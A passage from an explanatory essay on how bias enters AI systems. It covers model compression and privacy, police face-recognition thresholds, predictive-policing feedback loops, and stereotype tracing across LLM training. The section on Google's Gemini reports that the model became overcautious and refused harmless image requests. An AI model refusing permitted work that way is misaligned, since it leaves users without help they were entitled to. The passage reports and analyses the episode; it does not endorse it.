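Inverted pictures of clothes are very different from photos of people, whose appearance can be related to what they are doing. But the artificial groups let the researchers rule out hidden differences between the groups, which nobody can do with men and women in ordinary photos. They also averaged their results over 20 runs.

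### Smaller models, privacy, design and chance

Four other studies suggest that further choices also affect some groups more than others. Hooker and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, studied compression, which makes a network small enough for a phone, for example by deleting the weights that matter least. Compression barely changed overall accuracy, but the extra mistakes were concentrated in a small share of the pictures and disproportionately affected under-represented features. A weight that helps with only a few pictures contributes little to overall accuracy, so it is among the first to be deleted.

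*Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan et al., 2019) reports a similar pattern for differential privacy. At every step of training, this technique limits how far any single example can change the network, then adds random noise. Examples from a rare group tend to call for larger changes because the network is still getting them wrong, so the limit removes more of their effect. In a network that classified faces by gender, the technique reduced accuracy more for Black faces than for white ones.

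In *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, Dooley and colleagues (2023) used an automated search to find face-recognition networks that were both accurate and fair. On two widely used sets of celebrity faces, some of the designs they found were fairer and more accurate than the usual networks, and also outperformed existing methods for reducing bias. They concluded that biases are inherent in the design of networks, but an untrained network cannot meaningfully favour anyone. Their results support the weaker claim that designs differ in how much bias they develop from the same photos.

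Chance during training can also affect bias. Ganesh and colleagues (2023), in *On the Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained the same network repeatedly on the same data and got noticeably different gaps between groups, mainly because the network saw the examples in a different random order each time. Results for under-represented groups were the least stable, and changing the order in a single pass through the data could shift them with little effect on overall accuracy. Many fairness experiments may therefore mislead, because two methods compared on one training run each may differ only by chance.

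### Do these effects need unbalanced data?

A supporter of the data view can reply that these methods do harm only when the data are unbalanced. Much of the evidence supports this. PULSE made about as many mistakes on cats as on dogs after training on equal numbers of both, and Hall and colleagues found no amplification without a link in the data. Compression and privacy protection mainly hurt groups with few examples.

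But training on equal numbers did not always remove the bias. When Jalal and colleagues shrank the photos to a single pixel, PULSE got 319 of 500 cats wrong and only 183 of 500 dogs, even though it had been trained on equal numbers of each. PULSE also kept a strong racial bias after training on a balanced set of faces, while posterior sampling and DDRM did much better with the same photos.

Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, give a mathematical account of how this can happen. They compare two ways of serving two groups. A developer can train a separate model for each group or a single model for both, and in either case one group may end up with a larger error than the other. Their measure of amplification is:

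amplification = gap in error with one shared model / gap in error with separate models

If the error gap between two groups is 2 points with separate models and 6 points with a shared one, the amplification is 3. Any value above 1 means that sharing a model widened the gap. Subramonian and colleagues show that, for simple models, the value can exceed 1 even when the two groups are the same size. The value also depends on the number of adjustable weights, the strength of regularisation and the length of training, and some gaps remain however large the model becomes. Zhao and colleagues measured a different kind of amplification, in the model's predictions rather than its errors.

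The groups in this theory still differ in other ways. In one of the main examples, the features of one group vary twice as much as those of the other, and the right predictions follow a different rule in each group. So the reply can still hold if "balanced" means that the groups are alike in every way that affects learning. But no real dataset of people meets that standard. Men and women in photos differ in their clothes and surroundings as well as in number, and the experiment by Wang, Zhao and colleagues on balanced labels had already shown that a network can learn such differences even when they are unlabelled.

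The experiments also allow a rough answer to whether data or method contributes more, a question LeCun and his critics left open. In the test with 20% cats, PULSE got 81% of the cats wrong. Switching to posterior sampling reduced this to 56%, keeping PULSE but balancing the training photos reduced it to 32%, and doing both reduced it to 24%. Data mattered more for the cats, although balancing also raised PULSE's error on dogs from 2% to 36%.

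For faces, the method contributed more than the data. PULSE changed the race of 65% of people when its training photos were mostly of white people. Balancing the photos reduced this only to 59%, whereas switching to posterior sampling, which also used a different generator, reduced it to 33%. Because the larger source of bias differed between the two experiments, a developer has to test both the data and the method on their own system to know where to start.

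## Can bias enter after training, through testing, settings and use?

After training fixes a model's weights, the people who test it, choose its settings and build it into a product can still make its results more or less fair. In most documented cases, a later decision exposed people to a weakness the model already had, but in a few, the later decision caused most of the harm.

### Test sets that barely count some people

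Developers use tests to decide which model to keep and whether to release it, although a test does not change the model itself. Darker-skinned women made up only 7.4% of Adience and 4.4% of IJB-A, the two test sets that Buolamwini and Gebru examined before they built their own. A program that misclassified all of these women but made no other mistakes would still score 92.6% on Adience and 95.6% on IJB-A.

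Suppose a company has to choose between two programs. Program A gets 35% of darker-skinned women wrong, about as many as the worst commercial products of 2017, and 1% of everyone else. Program B gets 5% of darker-skinned women wrong and 3% of everyone else. The overall error rate is the average of the two groups' rates, weighted by their share of the test set. On IJB-A, this gives:

- **Program A:** 0.044 × 35% + 0.956 × 1% = 2.5%
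- **Program B:** 0.044 × 5% + 0.956 × 3% = 3.1%

The same calculation gives different winners on different test sets:

| Test set | Share of darker-skinned women | Accuracy of Program A | Accuracy of Program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| IJB-A | 4.4% | 97.5% | 96.9% |
| Adience | 7.4% | 96.5% | 96.9% |
| Buolamwini and Gebru's portraits | 21.3% | 91.8% | 96.6% |

A company that relied on IJB-A would release Program A, which fails darker-skinned women seven times as often. The ranking changes once darker-skinned women make up more than 6.25% of the test set.

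Separate results for each group would reveal the problem with Program A, but they are imprecise when a group is small. In a test set of 500 people, 4.4% is 22 women, and a 35% error rate measured on them has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

An unsuitable metric can also hide a problem, even when the test set is balanced. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) provides an example from tests of British police software. When the person in a photo was in the database and the laboratory applied no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, so no group could do noticeably worse than another. Once the laboratory set a threshold, groups differed both in how often the software missed the right person and in how often it offered a match for somebody who was not in the database.

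### One police system at five thresholds

British police use this software, made by Cognitec, to identify people in pictures from security cameras, phones and doorbells. It compares each picture with about 19 million custody photos. Forces run around 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test, and a trained operator and an investigating officer check any match before acting on it.

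The laboratory photographed 401 people, recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets. It searched for them among roughly 180,000 custody photos, with about 30,000 for each sex in each of three ethnic groups (Asian, Black and white).

A false match here means that the software returns at least one candidate above the threshold when the person in the original picture is not in the database. That person is not affected, but the person wrongly matched could become a suspect. A correct match means that the right person is among the top two candidates and above the threshold.

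| Threshold | False matches: Black | Asian | White | Correct matches: Black | Asian | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 51.0% | 43.7% | 11.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| 0.75 | 23.7% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 99.5% | 100.0% | 99.1% |
| 0.80 | 5.5% | 4.0% | 0.04% | 99.2% | 99.4% | 98.7% |
| 0.85 | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 96.8% | 99.2% | 96.9% |
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.9% | 97.9% | 91.3% |

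The model is the same in every row. When a person isn't in the database, the software still finds the stored face most like theirs and scores the resemblance. The top score was above 0.7 in 71.6% of such searches for Black women, above 0.8 in 9.9%, and never above 0.9. For white women, the figures were 14.9%, 0.1% and zero. In these searches, a threshold of 0.7 would therefore produce false matches far more often for Black women than for white women, while a threshold of 0.9 would produce none for either group.

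Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 reduced the gap between the false-match rates for Black and white people from 39 percentage points to about 5. But the ratio between the two rates rose from about 4 to more than 100, because false matches for white people almost disappeared. The gap is more useful than the ratio for judging how many people the software puts at risk, since the ratio can grow while everyone's risk falls.

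At 0.9 the software made no false matches for any group, but it missed more genuine ones, and it missed the most for Black people. Black men had the lowest rate of correct matches, at 83.0%. At 0.8, Black women had most of the false matches, with a rate of 9.9% against 0.4% for Black men, a difference that a single figure for each ethnic group would have hidden.

These rates do not predict results in real police work. Only 60 of the 401 people were Black women, so the 9.9% rate for them has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points. The photos were also mostly sharp and well posed, and the real database is about a hundred times larger, so the software has many more chances to find a lookalike.

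The choice of whom to search for also matters. The laboratory recalculated its results at a threshold of 0.7 as if the mix of people in the search photos had matched recent arrests. The share of Black women among the wrongly returned top candidates fell from 37% to 9%, and the laboratory concluded that the mix of search photos can matter more than bias in the algorithm. But Black women accounted for only about 1% of those arrests, so they were still heavily over-represented among the false matches.

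### What the police lost by raising the threshold

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, then reversed the decision the following month after forces complained about getting fewer leads. According to council documents obtained by Wilding and Boffey, the change greatly reduced the impact of bias but cut the share of searches with a potential match from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that would be a drop from 14,000 such searches to 3,500.

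The 56% and 14% figures do not show how many of the lost matches were correct. In the laboratory, a threshold of 0.85 removed nearly all the false matches and kept 97.4% of the correct ones. But the police probably lost many useful leads along with the false ones, because a correct match from a blurred security camera image may score far lower than one from a good photo.

The Home Office and the chiefs' council would not tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. But the *Summary* says that the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the setting police use. In the laboratory's results, the overall rate was 99.0% at a threshold of 0.8 and higher at lower thresholds, which suggests that police use a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, or none. The groups differed most in false matches at those settings.

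One alternative is to set a separate threshold for each group, which Suresh and Guttag list among the ways to adjust a model after training. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.85 for Black women alone would have cut their false matches from 9.9% to 1.2%, while lowering their correct matches only from 99.4% to 98.0%. But the police would have to guess the race and sex of every unknown person they searched for, and a rule that treats people differently by race could be hard to defend in court.

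Another option is to use a better model. The Home Office has bought an algorithm from Idemia for a new national service. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that the algorithm found every correct match and made no false ones, for any group, over a wide range of thresholds. The police had therefore faced a trade-off between leads and fairness partly because of their software. In December 2025 the Home Office planned to start operational tests of a replacement in early 2026.

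The threshold pattern in Cognitec's software also appeared in an earlier test of software from the Japanese company NEC. According to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*, the laboratory found no false matches at thresholds of 0.64 and above, but significantly more false matches for Black people at 0.58 and 0.56. Each company has its own scale, so 0.64 on one system is not equivalent to 0.64 on another.

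### Google's correction for diversity

People who use a chatbot rarely see a trained model's raw output. The company may have tuned the model for that product, added hidden instructions to every request, or filtered the model's inputs and outputs. Google had trouble with adjustments like these in its Gemini app in February 2024, three weeks after adding a feature that could draw people.

Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, gave the company's explanation. Raghavan, then a senior vice president, wrote that Google had tuned the feature to avoid known problems with image generators. One aim was to show a range of people. Someone who asks for a picture of football players, for instance, probably does not want them all to be of one ethnicity. Google named two things that went wrong:

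1. The tuning did not allow for requests that clearly should not produce a range, such as those about a particular historical setting or "a white veterinarian with a dog".
2. Over time, the model became much more cautious than Google had intended and refused some harmless requests altogether.

Some of Gemini's pictures were inaccurate or offensive, and Google stopped the app from drawing people while it worked on a fix. Raghavan wrote that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to draw any particular group.

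Training data alone is a poor explanation for Gemini's failure. The face generator behind PULSE drew mostly white people, an example of uncorrected skew. Google attributed Gemini's bad pictures to its own attempt to counteract that kind of skew in the data.

Raghavan did not say whether "tuning" meant further training, hidden instructions or both. He stressed that the Gemini app was separate from Google's underlying models, including Imagen 2, the image model Google had built the feature on. This places the fault in the product, but he did not identify which part Google had to change.

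Google had also applied a sensible rule too widely. Showing a range of doctors is fair to everyone when many people ask for a doctor without giving details, but the same rule may produce a false picture when someone specifies a place and century. Testing the tuning only on requests without details would have missed this problem. Google promised extensive testing before it turned the feature back on.

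### The complaints of August 2026

In August 2026, Google faced complaints of a different kind about AI Overviews, the summaries it generates at the top of its search results, and later about its Gemini chatbot. After a Reddit user noticed the problem, Tangermann and Christian (2026), in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*, searched for "I'm alone with an African". The summary suggested locking the door, moving somewhere safe and calling the emergency services if the user felt unsafe. They got similar advice for an Indian, but for a Briton the summary suggested making a cup of tea.

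The French comedian Alicia C'est Tout made the problem famous in France with a video posted on 23 August. Hajdari (2026) describes her comparison in *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian*. A search about being alone with an Italian returned remarks about charm and animated conversation, while the same search about an Algerian returned police contact numbers.

The pattern was not entirely consistent, since the answer for a Haitian was that nationality makes no difference. In *Reflections on Google's AI Overview for “am alone with a muslim” query*, the search researcher Mitra (2026) reported getting a harmful answer for "muslim" but not for "christian" or "hindu", while other users reported harmful answers for other religions. He suggested that results varied with the user, the place and the time, and that Google might be choosing at random among possible answers. A single screenshot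 is therefore weak evidence about any one nationality, though so many similar reports are hard to explain by chance.

On 20 August, Google replied on X that the results "are not what they should be" and that it was working on improvements. It said the answers depended on the exact search and were not specific to any one group. By 26 August, the same searches returned generic replies or requests for more context.

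Google's only known explanation is second-hand. According to Drecksler (2026), in *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews that told users to call*, Google told Futurism, which published Tangermann and Christian's tests, that the word "alone" had tripped a safety flag. This is plausible, since someone who types "I'm alone with" a person may be frightened. Drecksler adds that a search about being alone with someone from the US city of Virginia Beach still produced the warning after Google had corrected the searches about nationalities.

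But a flag on "alone" should have affected every version of the search equally. It can explain why a warning was possible, but not why the searches about Africans and Indians produced one while the search about Britons produced a joke about tea. Either the model's learned associations or the web pages used for the summary must have led the system to treat the groups differently.

Comparisons with other chatbots suggest that learned associations played a part. Saliou (2026), in *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans, Gemini, ChatGPT et Claude présentent des*, repeated the experiment on Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. To varying degrees, all three were more favourable to the Western nationalities she tried than to several African ones, and all three portrayed Roma people as dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic do not share Google's safety flag, but all three companies train on large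 amounts of internet text. The design of each product still affected what users saw, since Gemini reacted to the bare statement while ChatGPT and Claude gave comparable answers only when asked a direct question.

The web pages may have contributed too. A month earlier, people had complained that AI Overviews answered "is it ok to only want a white doctor?" differently from the same question about a Black doctor. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response* (2026), Google blamed the sites it had drawn the answer from. If Google is right, the bias entered during the search, from text that may not have been in the training data. Google could test this by rerunning the August searches with the safety flag off, and again without web pages, but it has not published such a test.

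### How a system can create its own evidence

Use can also introduce bias gradually, when a system's decisions determine the data it learns from next. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) examines software that assigns police patrols based on where officers have previously recorded crime. Officers find crime only where they go, so the records partly reflect where they patrolled.

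Suppose officers have the same 10% chance of finding a crime on any visit to Area A or Area B, but past habits send 90% of visits to Area A. Over 1,000 visits, they record about 90 crimes in Area A and 10 in Area B. These records seem to justify sending 90% of the next patrols to Area A, and software that relies on them will keep repeating that split even though the areas are alike.

A small real difference can grow into a huge one. Suppose the chance is 10% in Area A and 11% in Area B, so that a fair split would send 52.4% of patrols to B. The police start with an even split and then divide each round of patrols according to the crimes found in the round before:

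| Round | Patrols sent to Area A | Patrols sent to Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| After 1 round | 47.6% | 52.4% |
| After 10 rounds | 27.8% | 72.2% |
| After 25 rounds | 8.4% | 91.6% |

The first update gives the right answer, but the next update counts the difference again, because B now has both more crime per visit and more visits. The ratio of patrols in B to patrols in A grows by a factor of 1.1 every round.

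Ensign and colleagues prove a similar result for software that keeps all its past records. They represent the records as an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each area. Each day, the police draw a ball to decide where to go, put it back, and add another of the same colour if they find a crime. If the chance of finding a crime is 10% in the first area and 11% in the second, practically every patrol eventually goes to the second. If the two areas have equal crime and the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the long-run share of patrols in either area is equally likely to be any figure from 0 to 100%.

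In the model, officers find crime at the true rate wherever they go, so neither their prejudice nor false records can explain the result. In practice, if one ethnic group mostly lives in the favoured area, its members will face more of the stops and arrests.

Residents' crime reports reduce the problem, because people can report crimes even when no officer is nearby. If these reports reflect the true crime rates and count as much as officers' own discoveries, the paper's formula gives Area A 46.4% of patrols in the second example, close to the correct 47.6%. The result is much less reassuring if residents of some areas are less likely to report crimes, and Ensign and colleagues warn that reporting varies by area and type of crime.

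They also simulated patrols in Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use as the true crime rate. When patrols were split between the two areas with the most recorded incidents, the top area should have received 56.7% of them. The urn model sent it 100% when updated only with what officers found. Results from PredPol, a commercial program, varied wildly from one simulated year to another and did not settle on the right split.

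The police can keep the existing model and filter the data it receives. If 90% of patrols go to Area A, they discard from the data 90% of the crimes officers discover there, and only 10% of those discovered in Area B. In the first example, this leaves 9 crimes in each area, which correctly reflects that the areas are alike. With this filter, PredPol's predictions in the simulation still fluctuated, but around the correct split.

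The filter works because the problem was in the records, as a supporter of the data view could point out, but the software's own decisions had skewed those records. Cleaning the original dataset would not have been enough, since even an urn that starts balanced can drift to any split.

### Is this bias in the model, or misuse?

A developer might reply that these are cases of misuse, and that a sound model should not be blamed for a customer's bad settings. Cognitec made a similar argument about the British police. The police were still using version 5.5 of its software when it had reached 5.9, and the company said its upgrades had greatly reduced the bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

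The police case partly supports the reply. The same weights produced a large gap in false matches at a threshold of 0.7 and no gap at 0.9, and the police went back to the lower threshold after learning about the gap. They also told few people. Emily Keaney, a deputy commissioner at the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that her office had heard of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the police and the Home Office.

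Yet the model gave higher scores to incorrect matches for Black women before anyone chose a threshold. The police and crime commissioners who oversee local forces called this an "in-built bias" in a joint statement, Preston, Lowe and colleagues' *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report*. The model and the settings are both partly at fault, because a different model would have treated the groups more equally in the same job, and so would the same model with different settings.

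Misuse is a poor description of the other cases. The people who asked Gemini for pictures, or told a search engine whom they were with, were using Google's products in an ordinary way, and Google had built both the models and the products. A police force would not be misusing patrol software by feeding its new records back into it either, because the software is designed to learn from them. The reply works best when a customer ignores a clear limit set by the maker, as a clinic would by using a program on children when the maker had approved it only for adults.

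Calling something misuse identifies who made the mistake but doesn't settle whether the results were biased. Someone the police question after a false match has the same complaint whether the model or the threshold caused the error. The Home Office chose to replace the algorithm, which would make little sense if the threshold had been the only problem.

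## Where does bias arise in large language models?

Large language models pick up most of their stereotyped associations early in pre-training, when they learn to predict general text. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. Post-training, which shapes how a model answers, changed the associations much less. But a bias that appears during pre-training may not come only from the training text, because chance and the model's design also affect what it learns.

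### Testing with pairs of sentences

A language model assigns a probability to every sentence, so researchers can test it for bias without asking it a question. They write two sentences that differ by a word or so, one of which fits a stereotype, and check which one gets the higher probability. One pair is "Old people can't learn new tricks" and "Young people can't learn new tricks". In another pair, one sentence describes Italy as full of lazy people and the other describes it as full of diligent people.

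Longer sentences tend to be less probable, because each extra piece of text multiplies the probability by a number below 1. Yahia and colleagues therefore divide the logarithm of a sentence's probability by its length in bytes, which in English is roughly the number of characters. Suppose the sentence about old people has 33 characters and a log probability of −33, while the one about young people has 35 characters and a log probability of −38.5. The results are −1.0 and −1.1 per character, so the model prefers the stereotype. The bias score is the share of pairs in which this happens:

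bias score = pairs in which the stereotyped sentence wins / all pairs

A score of 50% means the model rates the stereotyped sentence higher than the alternative half the time. The score counts small differences in rating the same as large ones.

Yahia and colleagues mainly used two collections of English sentences. CrowS-Pairs has 1,677 pairs covering subjects such as race, age and disability, and the part of StereoSet that they used has 2,106 examples about race, profession, gender and religion.

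### The first 7% of pre-training

OLMo 2 is a family of models whose developers have released checkpoints from every stage of training. The most detailed results come from the smallest OLMo 2 model tested, which has about a billion weights. The table gives its CrowS-Pairs scores overall and for some categories.

| Stereotypes about | Number of pairs | Before training | After 130,000 steps | End of pre-training | After post-training |
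|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All categories | 1,677 | 46.1% | 58.1% | 59.7% | 59.7% |
| Race or colour | 508 | 52.6% | 58.5% | 59.4% | 56.3% |
| Gender | 320 | 56.9% | 63.4% | 64.7% | 65.6% |
| Social class or occupation | 190 | 47.4% | 63.2% | 71.1% | 70.5% |
| Religion | 111 | 20.7% | 43.2% | 43.2% | 44.1% |
| Physical appearance | 72 | 43.1% | 66.7% | 62.5% | 70.8% |

The first 130,000 steps are about 7% of pre-training, and much of the change came sooner. The overall score had reached 54.9% after 10,000 steps, or half a percent of pre-training. It stayed between 57% and 61% from step 130,000 to the end of pre-training. A score near 59% on this many pairs has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, so some of that variation may be noise. Larger OLMo 2 models and a model from the Pythia family also acquired their bias early.

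The scores before training show a flaw in the test. An untrained model has learned nothing about religion, yet it preferred the stereotyped sentence in only 20.7% of the religion pairs. It gives nearly the same probability to every fragment of text, so it probably favoured sentences whose words split into fewer fragments for their length. Training more than doubled the religion score to 44.1%, which on its own would suggest a mild preference against stereotypes. The change during training is therefore better evidence of what a model learned than the final score's distance from 50%.

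### Words that appear together

Yahia and colleagues suggest that models learn stereotypes early because stereotypes are common patterns of words. A model learning which words go together also learns that some groups appear near some descriptions more often than others. Consistent with this explanation, the bias score rose during the same period as the model's ability to predict the last word of a passage.

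To check this explanation, they measured how strongly words go together in samples of the models' own training text. They used pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI = log₂(how often two words appear together / how often they would by chance)

Suppose "Italy" and "lazy" appear within 40 words of each other twice as often as chance would predict, while "Italy" and "diligent" do so exactly as often as chance would. The PMI is 1 for the first pair and 0 for the second, so the text leans towards the stereotype by 1.

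They then compared this lean with each model's preferences, after adjusting for sentence length and word frequency. Before training, the two had no positive relationship. From step 2,000 onwards, the models tended to show a stronger stereotyped preference on pairs with a stronger lean in the text. This held for both OLMo 2 and Pythia and on both collections of sentences.

The result fits the view that bias comes from training data, since a model's preferences vary from pair to pair in line with its own training text. But counting nearby words treats an article that criticises a stereotype the same as one that repeats it, and cannot show what the model would have learned from different text.

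### The same text with different random seeds

Researchers can separate the effects of chance from those of the training text by training the same model several times. Yahia and colleagues compared ten Pythia models, each with 410 million weights, whose developers had used the same text and design but different random seeds. A seed is a number that determines a model's starting weights and the order in which it gets its training text.

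The ten overall scores were close together, from 48.8% to 52.8% on CrowS-Pairs and from 56.6% to 59.5% on StereoSet. Scores for physical appearance varied more, from 45.8% to 65.3%, a difference of 19.44 percentage points.

That difference is 14 pairs out of 72. The gender scores also differed by 14 pairs, but there are 320 gender pairs, so the range was only 4.4 points. The spread for physical appearance is wide partly because there are so few pairs. Even so, the content of the text cannot explain it, because all ten models were trained on the same text.

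Developers could not reliably reduce bias by picking a good seed. The model with the most neutral CrowS-Pairs score, 50.1%, scored 57.9% on StereoSet, close to the ten-model average of 58.3%.

### Different text with similar results

Yahia and colleagues also compared 25 models that shared a design and a training budget but had different data recipes, meaning different mixtures of sources and different filters. Each model had about a billion weights and had trained on 100 billion tokens (fragments of text). Overall scores ran from 52% to just under 60% on CrowS-Pairs and from 59% to 64% on StereoSet. Most recipes gave a similar profile across the categories, and changing a recipe often helped in one place and hurt in another:

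- Removing posts from the discussion site Reddit brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests, but moved the race scores in opposite directions.
- Removing Flan, a collection of tasks written as instructions, lowered the overall CrowS-Pairs score but raised the one for physical appearance.
- Keeping only the top 10% of documents, as ranked by a quality filter, raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one collection of web text and lowered it by 1.85 for another.
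- A mixture of 75% from one collection and 25% from another scored 63.5% on StereoSet, higher than either collection alone (61.9% and 61.0%).

Many of these differences may be due to chance. The comparison used one seed per recipe. The CrowS-Pairs scores had a standard deviation of 1.8 points across recipes, not much more than the 1.2 points across seeds in the smaller Pythia models.

One change was larger than the full range across the ten seeds. The strictest version of a filter that selects educational text lowered the CrowS-Pairs score from 59.2% to 52.0%, while a looser version lowered it to 55.4%. On StereoSet, however, the strictest version lowered the score only from 61.9% to 60.0%, so the size of the improvement depended on the test.

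Text may still matter despite these results, because all 25 recipes draw heavily on English web text, which contains many of the same stereotypes whatever the mixture. A better test of the view that bias comes from data would change only the stereotyped patterns in the text.

### Swapping the pronouns

For *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) saved checkpoints of their models and recorded the exact order of the training text. This let them repeat the last 7% of pre-training (21 billion tokens) with the same text in the same order, except that feminine pronouns replaced the masculine ones. They did this for models of four sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and for one of them they also repeated the last 21%.

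They then tested the models with WinoBias, which measures whether a model links occupations to stereotyped pronouns. The preference for the stereotyped pronoun fell at every model size, and in the largest model it reversed. Gender bias scores on CrowS-Pairs also fell, most clearly in the larger models, which had started out more biased. The models remained nearly as good at predicting ordinary text.

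The Pythia experiment changed only the pronouns in the training text, so it is stronger evidence that text causes bias than any comparison of training recipes. It also suggests that the early plateau in OLMo 2 was not necessarily permanent. OLMo 2's bias score levelled off while the model continued to train on much the same kind of text, whereas in the Pythia models, changing the text in the last 7% of pre-training was enough to shift the associations.

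The swap is a crude remedy, though. Text with almost no "he" or "him" misrepresents the world, and in the largest model the swap replaced one bias with another. Gender is also unusual because English expresses so much of it through a few pronouns, whereas replacing a handful of words would not remove stereotypes about nationalities.

### Tracing a stereotype inside a model

Post-training could reduce a stereotype by removing the association, or it could leave the association in place and change only the answers. Yahia and colleagues looked inside the models using a technique called activation patching. As a model processes a sentence, it calculates a set of numbers, called activations, for each piece of text at each of its layers. The technique has three steps, shown here with the sentences about Italy:

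1. Run the model on both sentences, record the activations and measure how strongly it prefers "lazy" to "diligent".
2. Add random noise to the numbers that represent "Italy" and run the model again. This hides the country, so the preference should weaken.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the original activation for one piece of text at one layer. If much of the preference returns, that activation helps to produce it.

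They measure how much of the preference returns:

share recovered = (restored preference − noisy preference) / (original preference − noisy preference)

If the original preference is 0.5, the noise reduces it to 0.1, and restoring one activation raises it to 0.4, then the restoration recovers 0.3 of the 0.4 lost, or 75%.

Yahia and colleagues applied this to stereotypes about gender, race and profession in small OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models. The activations that mattered were in mostly the same places before and after post-training. The team then copied activations from each pre-trained model into its post-trained version, and vice versa. The transferred activations restored the preference about as well as a model's own.

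The strength of the preferences changed modestly and in different directions. For professions, it rose by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and 9.7% in Qwen2.5 but fell by 8.9% in Llama 3.2. For race, it fell slightly in all three models.

These results are good evidence that the associations survive post-training, but they are less surprising given how little the weights changed. Yahia and colleagues compared the weights before and after post-training using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of numbers point in exactly the same direction. The typical similarity was 0.987 for Llama 3.2 and above 0.995 for the other two models. Activations are likely to be interchangeable between models this similar. Small changes in weights can still matter a great deal to users, since they are enough to turn a program that continues text into one that answers questions.

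### Swapping the post-training data

Another way to compare the stages is to give two models each other's post-training data. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky did this in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) for 32 cognitive biases, or systematic errors of judgement. One is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects an estimate. To test for it, they asked a model what percentage to allocate to some purpose, then asked again after mentioning 74%. The model shows the bias if its second answer is closer to 74%. *Instructed to Bias* (2023), an earlier paper they co-wrote, had left open whether such biases come from pre-training, later training or both.

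Itzhak and colleagues used two base models (models with only pre-training), OLMo-7B and T5-11B. Each had its own usual set of instruction data, which pairs requests with suitable answers. The researchers trained versions of each model on each set, with three seeds per combination. Models with the same instruction data should have had similar biases if that data were the main source of bias, whereas the similarity should have been between models with the same base if the base mattered more.

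The base model mattered more than the instruction data. The researchers measured how well the models formed groups, on a scale from −1 to 1. Grouping them by base model scored 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by instruction data and 0.014 for random groups. The order was the same for models based on Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had already trained on two shared sets of instruction data. But 0.104 is still low, so the groups overlapped a good deal.

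The base models had often shown very little of the bias. On one measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, OLMo went from 0.04 to −0.32 after its usual instruction training, and T5 went from −0.03 to 0.50. The same kind of training pushed the two models in opposite directions, and those directions mostly held after the swap. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pre-training creates a hidden tendency that later training brings out. Someone who blames post-training could fairly reply that without it, users would have seen little of the bias.

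The experiment supports the view that these biases arise mainly in pre-training, but it does not show that the training text causes them. OLMo and T5 differ in size and design as well as in training text, and the swap could not separate the effects of these differences. Only a few of the 32 biases, such as stereotyping and favouring one's own group, concern how a model treats groups of people.

### Reward models that inherit values

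Pre-training can also affect the tools that developers use in post-training, such as reward models. A reward model scores possible answers so that developers can train a chatbot to give answers with high scores. Developers usually build a reward model by training an existing language model on people's choices between pairs of answers.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), Christian, Thompson and colleagues examined ten leading reward models based on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Gemma-based models gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", while Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills".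 In one comparison, the top answer was a form of "Love" for the Gemma-based model and "Freedom" for the Llama-based one, although the same developer had trained both on the same human choices. The researchers found the same difference in the original pre-trained models.

They also trained their own reward models from both starting points on identical data. With about 77,000 human choices, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped closing. Overcoming most of the difference between Gemma and Llama took roughly 100,000 choices or more, and models based on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after that many.

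These are differences in values rather than stereotypes about groups, and a preference for "love" or "freedom" does not obviously harm anyone. But they make it harder to treat post-training as an independent correction, because the model that grades the answers also gets some of its preferences from pre-training.

### Representation and association after post-training

Post-training can change how often a group appears in a model's answers without changing what the model associates with it. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) studied this in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, using 220 occupations and the first version of OLMo. They sampled up to 100,000 training documents for each occupation and counted the male and female words in sentences that mentioned it. Only 28 of the 220 appeared more often with female words, led by "homemaker" at 84.8%.

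Three versions of the model then wrote more than 3 million long-form responses about people at work, using prompts such as "On a typical day". The version with only pre-training closely followed the proportions of men and women in its training text, but made women slightly rarer still. The two versions with instruction training mentioned women more often but kept the stereotyped links between jobs and gender.

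Instruction training can make women appear more often in a model's output without reducing the gap between jobs. Suppose that women make up 10% of the engineers and 70% of the nurses in the output before instruction training, and 30% and 90% afterwards. Their share rises in both jobs, but the gap stays at 60 points. A test that only counts women would show an improvement, but a test that compares their share across jobs would not.

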